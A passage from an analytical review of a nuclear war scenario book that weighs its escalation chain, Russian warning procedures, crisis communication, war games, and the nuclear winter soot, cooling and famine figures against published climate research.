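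Podvig's own writing suggests that a hasty Russian launch is less likely than the book implies. He has argued that Soviet commanders did not plan to launch on warning alone and would have waited for signs of nuclear explosions on their territory. It is unclear whether Russia still works this way. He has also argued that officers who know their warning system is weak are less inclined to trust it.

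Radar is the other check. In earlier false alarms, it showed that no missiles were coming. The missiles in this case are real, but radar operators could still count them and calculate where they would land. A missile from Wyoming to Moscow sets off east of due north, and one to Pyongyang sets off northwest, so the two paths soon diverge. The path to Korea passes fairly near Vladivostok and Russia's Pacific submarine base, however, which might leave some doubt. When Russia launches in the book, the Minutemen have been flying for 17 minutes or a little more and are near the Bering Strait, roughly where radars in Siberia would begin to pick them up. The Russian president would therefore have to wait a few more minutes for a reliable answer.

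Russian doctrine allows the president to launch before any warhead lands but does not oblige him to. The version that Putin approved in November 2024 permits nuclear use on reliable information that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies, as the 2020 version did. The 2024 revision mainly widened the conditions for nuclear use in response to non-nuclear attacks. In 2018 Putin said that Russia would fire only after its warning system had tracked the missiles and established that they would land on Russian territory. He had reason to exaggerate what the system could do, but his statement at least suggests that Russian procedure includes checking where the missiles are headed.

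The book's plot became a little more plausible after publication, when Russia and North Korea signed a mutual defense treaty in June 2024. Missiles aimed at North Korea could now count, on paper, as an attack on a Russian ally. Russia would still have little reason to destroy itself for an ally that had started a nuclear war.

### The call to Moscow

Freedman objects that the book's ending depends on Washington being unable to reach Moscow and head off the disaster. In the book, an American general does reach his Russian counterpart at about minute 38, but the Russian answers, "Your president should have called us by now," and hangs up. Freedman's doubt still applies, because in 35 minutes the Americans have managed only one short conversation between generals.

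The two governments have other ways to communicate. The hotline, which they set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, carries written messages, and operators test it every hour. Since 1988 both governments have also run round-the-clock centers that exchange notices of missile tests. Someone in the Pentagon could have sent Moscow two sentences about North Korea before the president gave his order. James Ragland, a retired Air Force officer, similarly complains in his review for Air University that the book's determinism may hide the tools states have for managing a crisis, such as back channels and signals of intent.

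Jacobsen's best evidence is from November 2022, when a missile landed in Poland and early reports said it was Russian. General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, said about a day later that he had been unable to reach his Russian counterpart. This shows that a senior officer may not answer, even when NATO and Russia could be close to fighting. But the two men had spoken three weeks earlier, and both governments had other channels.

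She also argues that a call would not help unless the two presidents trusted each other. That is a stronger objection, because a country planning a surprise attack might send the same reassuring message. But the Russians could check much of that message. Their officers in Moscow have seen the news from California by minute 27, and Washington is burning by minute 33. They would have good reason to believe that the United States had been attacked and was retaliating against the attacker.

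### Proud Prophet and other war games

Jacobsen argues more broadly that a nuclear war can't be stopped once it starts. In Next Big Idea Club's *What to Expect if Nuclear War Breaks Out*, she writes that an American counterattack would "almost certainly" set off events that quickly spiral out of control. Her main evidence is Proud Prophet, a two-week war game that the Pentagon ran in 1983, in which Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and the country's top general secretly took part.

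The government has released the official record with nearly everything blacked out. Most of what outsiders know comes from Paul Bracken, a Yale professor who participated. In his 2012 book, *The Second Nuclear Age*, he writes that the American side used limited nuclear strikes to show resolve and persuade the Soviet side to stop. The Soviet team saw them as an attack on their nation and answered with a huge salvo. In the game, half a billion people died in the first exchanges. Jacobsen told 80,000 Hours that the players went through several scenarios and that every one ended in Armageddon, whoever was involved. The public record has too little detail to confirm this.

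Huessy objects that war games do not predict the future. Their designers build artificial situations to explore an idea, so a game that ends in general war does not show that a real conflict must. He is right, and Proud Prophet also differs from Jacobsen's scenario. It began with a confrontation between the superpowers, whereas her war begins with a third country and spreads to Russia through a misunderstanding. The game is a good reason not to assume that limited strikes will stay limited, but it provides little evidence about whether Russia would misread missiles on their way to Korea.

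Other war games have gone differently. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied 26 that American officials and experts played between 1958 and 1972, and found that the players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The journalist Fred Kaplan reports that two groups of officials under President Obama played out the same Russian nuclear strike on NATO. The deputies chose a reply without nuclear weapons, but their bosses chose to fire nuclear weapons at Belarus.

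This research doesn't prove that Jacobsen's president would hold back. Pauly's players were mostly deciding whether to use nuclear weapons first, and refusing to do that is easier than refusing to retaliate after an attack on an American city. People may also be calmer in a game than in a war. History is another guide, and *Politically unthinkable*, a scholarly article on nuclear scenarios, criticizes their authors for ignoring it. Since 1945, nuclear-armed states have been through many crises and some wars without using nuclear weapons. None of those crises began with a nuclear attack, however, so this record is also only partly relevant.

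### The odds of the whole chain

A story can be convincing at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. Suppose that North Korea has attacked, and that a war with Russia then requires five things:

1. The president orders a large nuclear reply within minutes.
2. The reply includes ICBMs that cross Russia.
3. Russia mistakes them for an attack on itself.
4. Washington fails to correct the mistake.
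5. Russia launches before any warhead lands.

If each has a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03, or 3 percent.

The 50 percent figure is only an illustration, and the combined probability depends heavily on it. If each step has a 70 percent chance, the combined probability is 17 percent, and at 90 percent it is 59 percent. Jacobsen's "almost certainly" would be right only if every step were close to certain. The evidence doesn't support that for the route over Russia or for the failure to communicate.

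The 3 percent figure also covers only one path to a larger war. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Jacobsen for 80,000 Hours, raised the possibility that an attack on North Korea could kill millions of people in China, and that China might retaliate. Russia could also join a war in Korea for reasons unrelated to a satellite error. The total risk of escalation is therefore higher than the risk of Jacobsen's sequence, though nobody can reliably estimate how much higher.

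## Whether the war would cause a nuclear winter that kills five billion

Most of the deaths in Jacobsen's book come after the last warhead lands, during a nuclear winter. Burning cities send up 150 teragrams (Tg), or 150 million metric tons, of soot that blocks sunlight. The world cools by about 15°C (27°F), rainfall drops by 45 percent, and five billion people die. Reviewers, even those who find the opening attack implausible, have mostly not challenged this part. The serious criticism comes from scientists, who have argued over nuclear winter for forty years, and most of it predates the book. Jacobsen reports one research group's findings fairly accurately. But those findings are based on a war that burns more cities than hers seems to, and nobody knows how much of the soot would rise high enough to cool the climate.

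### Where the figures come from

Jacobsen interviewed Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Colorado who helped introduce the idea of nuclear winter in 1983. He has since worked closely with Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University. All four of the book's figures match studies by Toon, Robock and their colleagues, but one figure measures something different from what the book says.

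| The book's figure | Closest match in the research |
|---|---|
| 150 Tg of soot | The amount that the 2007 and 2019 climate simulations assume |
| 15°C of cooling | 14.8°C over farmland; the global average is about 9°C |
| 45 percent less rain | The 2007 simulation; the 2019 one gives up to 58 percent |
| Five billion dead | 5.1 to 5.3 billion people without food, in a 2022 famine study |

The figure of 150 Tg of smoke comes from *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals*, by Robock, Oman and Stenchikov (2007). They chose it from the middle of an older range of 20 to 290 Tg, rather than calculating it, so that they could compare their results with earlier work. They put that much smoke over the United States and Russia in a NASA climate model and simulated ten years. In the simulation, the world cooled by 7 to 8°C and lost about 45 percent of its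 rain.

Toon, Robock and Turco (2008), in *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, calculated that the fires from a hypothetical war would produce 180 Tg of soot. They assumed that 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each would explode, the combined total that a 2002 treaty let the United States and Russia deploy.

In *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2019), Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues rounded this down to 150 Tg and repeated the 2007 experiment with a more detailed model, in which soot particles could stick together, grow and fall out of the air sooner. The soot did disappear faster, but the cooling in the first few years was slightly greater, peaking at about 9°C. The agreement between two quite different models is good evidence about what 150 Tg of soot would do to the climate, but not that a war would produce that much, because the researchers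 started both models with that amount.

Jacobsen seems to have applied a figure for farmland to the whole planet. The book's 15°C doesn't come from either simulation's global average, but it is very close to the 14.8°C that the famine study gives for cooling over the world's farmland at the worst point. Land cools much more than the ocean, so the book overstates the global cooling. The mistake does not exaggerate the hunger, which depends on how cold the fields get.

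### From burning cities to failed harvests

The flash of a nuclear explosion starts fires, and the blast starts more by wrecking buildings. If there is enough to burn and the weather is right, the fires can merge into a firestorm, a single huge fire whose heat drives a column of smoke upward. In the simulations, the smoke reaches the upper troposphere, roughly six to eight miles up. The troposphere is the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where nearly all weather happens.

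Soot is black, so it absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, and the warm air carries it higher. It soon enters the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. In the simulation by Coupe and colleagues, the soot spread over most of the Northern Hemisphere within a week and began to reach the Southern Hemisphere after two. Some climbed to about 50 miles. After three and a half years, more than a third was still in the air.

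In summaries of the book, the soot goes into the troposphere, which is also where the simulations start it, near the top. Sunlight then lifts most of it too high for rain to remove. Rain usually clears smoke from the troposphere within days or weeks, so the summaries' wording would be wrong only if it meant that the soot stayed there.

Researchers have observed this lifting on a small scale. In August 2017, smoke from a forest fire in British Columbia rose from about 7 miles to more than 12 within a few weeks as the sun heated it. The fire put only a few tenths of a teragram of smoke into the stratosphere, and a few percent of that was soot. The smoke's rise is good evidence that soot rises once it reaches the top of the troposphere, but not that a burning city would put much soot there.

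In the simulation, with 150 Tg of soot in the atmosphere, less than 40 percent of the usual sunlight reaches the ground for three years. The nightly low in Iowa rises above freezing only once in the first two years. Much of the interior of the United States has fewer than 50 frost-free days in a row, too few for its main crops. The summer monsoon in southern Asia collapses for at least seven years. Sunlight returns to normal after about a decade, which fits the ten-year winter in the book. The researchers call this "a near worst case scenario".

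### The five billion

Lili Xia of Rutgers led the famine study, which she published with Robock, Toon and others in Nature Food in 2022. Her team fed the simulated weather into a model of four major crops (maize, rice, soybeans and wheat) and the simulated ocean conditions into a model of fisheries. In the 150 Tg case, the world's crops provide about 90 percent fewer calories three to four years after the war. Fish can't replace those calories, because wild fish from the sea supply only about half a percent of the calories people eat.

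To estimate how many people would die from the loss of calories, the team had to guess what people would do. It assumed that stored food would run out in the first year, that countries would stop trading food, and that people would eat half of the grain they normally feed to animals. It also assumed that, within each country, as many people as possible would get just enough food to survive and everyone else would get none. Under these assumptions, 5.3 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the study would have no food by the end of the second year. If people also ate everything that households now waste, the number would fall to 5.1 billion.

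| Soot | Weapons assumed | People without food |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kilotons | 255 million |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kilotons | 1.4 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kilotons | 2.5 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 5.3 billion |

The first three rows describe wars between India and Pakistan, whose crowded cities would yield a lot of soot per weapon.

The study leaves out some things that would save lives, such as greenhouses, hardier crops, moving farms to warmer places, and foods like seaweed and mushrooms that need little light. It also doesn't subtract the 360 million people the explosions kill from the number who need feeding. But it ignores some things that would add deaths, including shortages of fuel and fertilizer, radioactive contamination, and damage to crops from ultraviolet light after the soot destroys part of the ozone layer. It is hard to say which omissions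 matter more.

Human choices would matter most in the cases with less soot. At 47 Tg, there would be enough food for everyone if people ate all the grain now grown for animals, wasted nothing and shared equally across the world. That is very unlikely after a nuclear war, but it means some of the 2.5 billion deaths would depend on politics. At 150 Tg, the world would have about 80 percent fewer calories, and even these measures could not save most people. The book's figure of five billion deaths is therefore a reasonable reading of the research if the war produces 150 Tg of soot.

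### How much soot the book's war would produce

The amount of soot is a product of four numbers:

area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that becomes soot × share of the soot that stays aloft

In the book, the Russian attack on the United States starts 1,000 fires of about 100 square miles each. Together they cover 100,000 square miles, or about 259 billion square meters. Suppose that each square meter holds 10 kilograms of material that burns, and that 2 percent of it turns into soot. Before any soot is lost to rain, the total is

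259 billion × 10 × 0.02 ≈ 52 billion kilograms, or 52 Tg.

| Inputs | Soot |
|---|---|
| 1,000 fires, 10 kg of fuel per square meter, 2 percent turned to soot | 52 Tg |
| The same, after rain removes a fifth | 41 Tg |
| The same as the first row, with half the fuel and half the share turned to soot | 13 Tg |
| The same as the first row, with 975 more fires in Russia | 102 Tg |
| The same as the first row, with 29 kg of fuel per square meter | 150 Tg |

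Reaching 150 Tg would take almost three times the soot in the first row. The fires could produce that much if cities held 29 kilograms of fuel per square meter, if each fire burned 290 square miles, or if cities held 20 kilograms of fuel per square meter and 2.9 percent of it turned to soot. If rain then removed a fifth of the soot, as Toon's group has assumed, the fires would have to produce about 190 Tg.

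The 975 American targets in Russia would add a lot, but probably not as much as the fourth row suggests. Many targets on both sides are missile silos and bases in open country, where there is less to burn. A fire of 100 square miles is also large for most modern warheads. The MIT Press Reader's *The Devastating Effects of Nuclear Weapons* gives a blast destruction radius of 4.4 miles for one megaton and 2 miles for 100 kilotons, or areas of about 61 and 13 square miles. Fire can spread well beyond the blast damage, so 100 square miles is believable for a one-megaton weapon but high for a 100-kiloton one.

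One online summary of the book gives the fires a radius of 100 to 200 miles. That is impossible, since 1,000 separate fires with a radius of even 100 miles would cover 31 million square miles, more than half of Earth's land. The correct figure is probably an area of 100 to 200 square miles, or a radius of about 6 to 8 miles.

The war in the studies has 4,400 explosions, all on urban targets, and the famine study puts some of those targets in China, which takes no part in Jacobsen's war. Her war has roughly 2,000 explosions, if one warhead hits each American target. Toon's 180 Tg comes to about 41,000 metric tons of soot per warhead, less than the 52,000 tons per fire in the calculation above. The gap between 52 and 150 Tg therefore comes mainly from the number of cities that burn. Her warheads are often larger than 100 kilotons, which reduces the difference but probably doesn't eliminate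 it.

A smaller amount of soot would still cause a catastrophe. Robock and colleagues simulated 50 Tg and found about half the cooling and half the loss of rain, lasting about as long. Under the famine study's assumptions, the fires in the book would leave more than two billion people without food, though probably fewer than five billion.

### Whether the soot would rise

Jacobsen said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that modern climate models have confirmed the warnings that Toon and others gave in the 1980s. This is a fair answer to people who think nuclear winter was a Cold War scare. But better climate models mainly improve predictions of how soot in the stratosphere would cool the Earth's surface, and the strongest doubts are about the fires that would produce the soot.

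In 2018 a team led by Jon Reisner at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory studied a war in which India and Pakistan use 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each. Toon and Robock had estimated that such a war would put about 5 Tg of soot into the upper atmosphere. Reisner's team simulated one of the fires in detail, using an area near Atlanta as its model of a city. The fire did not become a firestorm, and most of its smoke stayed low. The team scaled this up to 100 fires and estimated that they would produce about 3.7 Tg of soot, of which about 0.2 Tg would reach the stratosphere. It concluded that a nuclear winter was very unlikely.

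In a 2019 reply, Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen objected that an American suburb has far less to burn than a dense South Asian city, and that the simulation covered only 40 minutes, although city fires can burn for hours. The simulation also left out moisture in the air, which releases heat as it condenses and helps smoke rise. The Los Alamos team answered with runs that used more fuel and still found that little soot rose high enough.

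In 2020, researchers at the Livermore laboratory published their own simulations of the same war, which partly explain the disagreement. Smoke from sparse fuel stayed low and rain removed it within weeks, but much of the smoke from dense fuel rose high and cooled the world for several years. Both sides may therefore be roughly right about the city each had in mind.

The dispute was about a small war, so it doesn't directly test the 150 Tg, but it shows how much depends on the last of the four numbers. If only 5 percent of the soot stayed aloft, as Los Alamos found, the 52 Tg from the book's fires would become less than 3 Tg. That is probably too low for Jacobsen's war, because larger weapons burn larger areas and should push smoke higher. But American targets include many suburbs, and a suburb of Washington is more like one near Atlanta than like central Karachi.

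Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons, and Coupe's paper ends by calling for nuclear disarmament. This does not make their calculations wrong, but it is a reason for people outside the two groups to check them.

Naval Gazing (2022), a military blog, checked the soot estimates against the Australian bushfires of 2019 and 2020, which burned about 400 Tg of wood. By its calculation, the fires would have put at least 1 Tg of soot in the stratosphere under Toon and Robock's assumptions. The famine study itself puts the soot from the largest recent forest fires at no more than 0.02 Tg. The comparison is a reason not to assume that nearly all soot rises that high, but bushfires that move across country for months are a poor model for a city that ignites all at once.

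The Second World War is a closer comparison. American bombers burned about 180 square miles of Japanese cities in 1945. In a study listed on Robock's web page, *Climatic Consequences of Nuclear Conflict*, Robock and Brian Zambri looked for a resulting drop in temperature but could not establish that there was one. The temperature records are too uncertain to rule out a drop, and many of the fires were not firestorms.

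A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *nuclear winter scepticism*, presents an argument that the 2008 estimate of stratospheric soot is about 191 times too high, which would reduce it from 180 Tg to less than 1 Tg. The figure is the product of six corrections, most of them modest: 1.5, 2, 2, 1.5, 2.5 and 8.5. A commenter disputes several of these, and any errors in them would also multiply. The argument is therefore weak support for any particular amount of soot, but it shows how people who differ only moderately on each step can disagree about whether there would be a nuclear winter at all.

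### The official reviews

Congress requested an independent assessment, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee ran no simulations of its own and did not estimate how much soot a given war would produce, so its report neither confirms nor refutes the book's figure of 150 Tg. It found that the fires and their emissions are among the least certain steps between detonation and environmental effects. Researchers know much less about what there is to burn in cities than in forests. They are also unsure how rubble burns, how much of the smoke would be soot, and how much of it rain would remove. Modern building materials may make the fires of the 1940s a poor guide.

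The committee also questioned the size of the wars that researchers study. Some earlier work assumed that countries would fire their entire arsenals, but the National Academies thought they would more likely use about half. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, close to the number in Jacobsen's war and less than half the number behind the 150 Tg soot estimate. At the report's launch, the committee urged researchers to look less at extreme cases and more at the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. This is the most authoritative criticism that applies to the book's nuclear winter, although the committee was writing about the science, not Jacobsen.

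A second review is under way at the United Nations, where the General Assembly voted in December 2024 to set up a panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war, over the objections of Russia, Britain and France. Its scope is wider than that of the National Academies' review, which left out radioactive fallout. It is due to report in 2027. The panel will face the same gap in the evidence unless researchers first learn more about what modern cities contain and how they burn.
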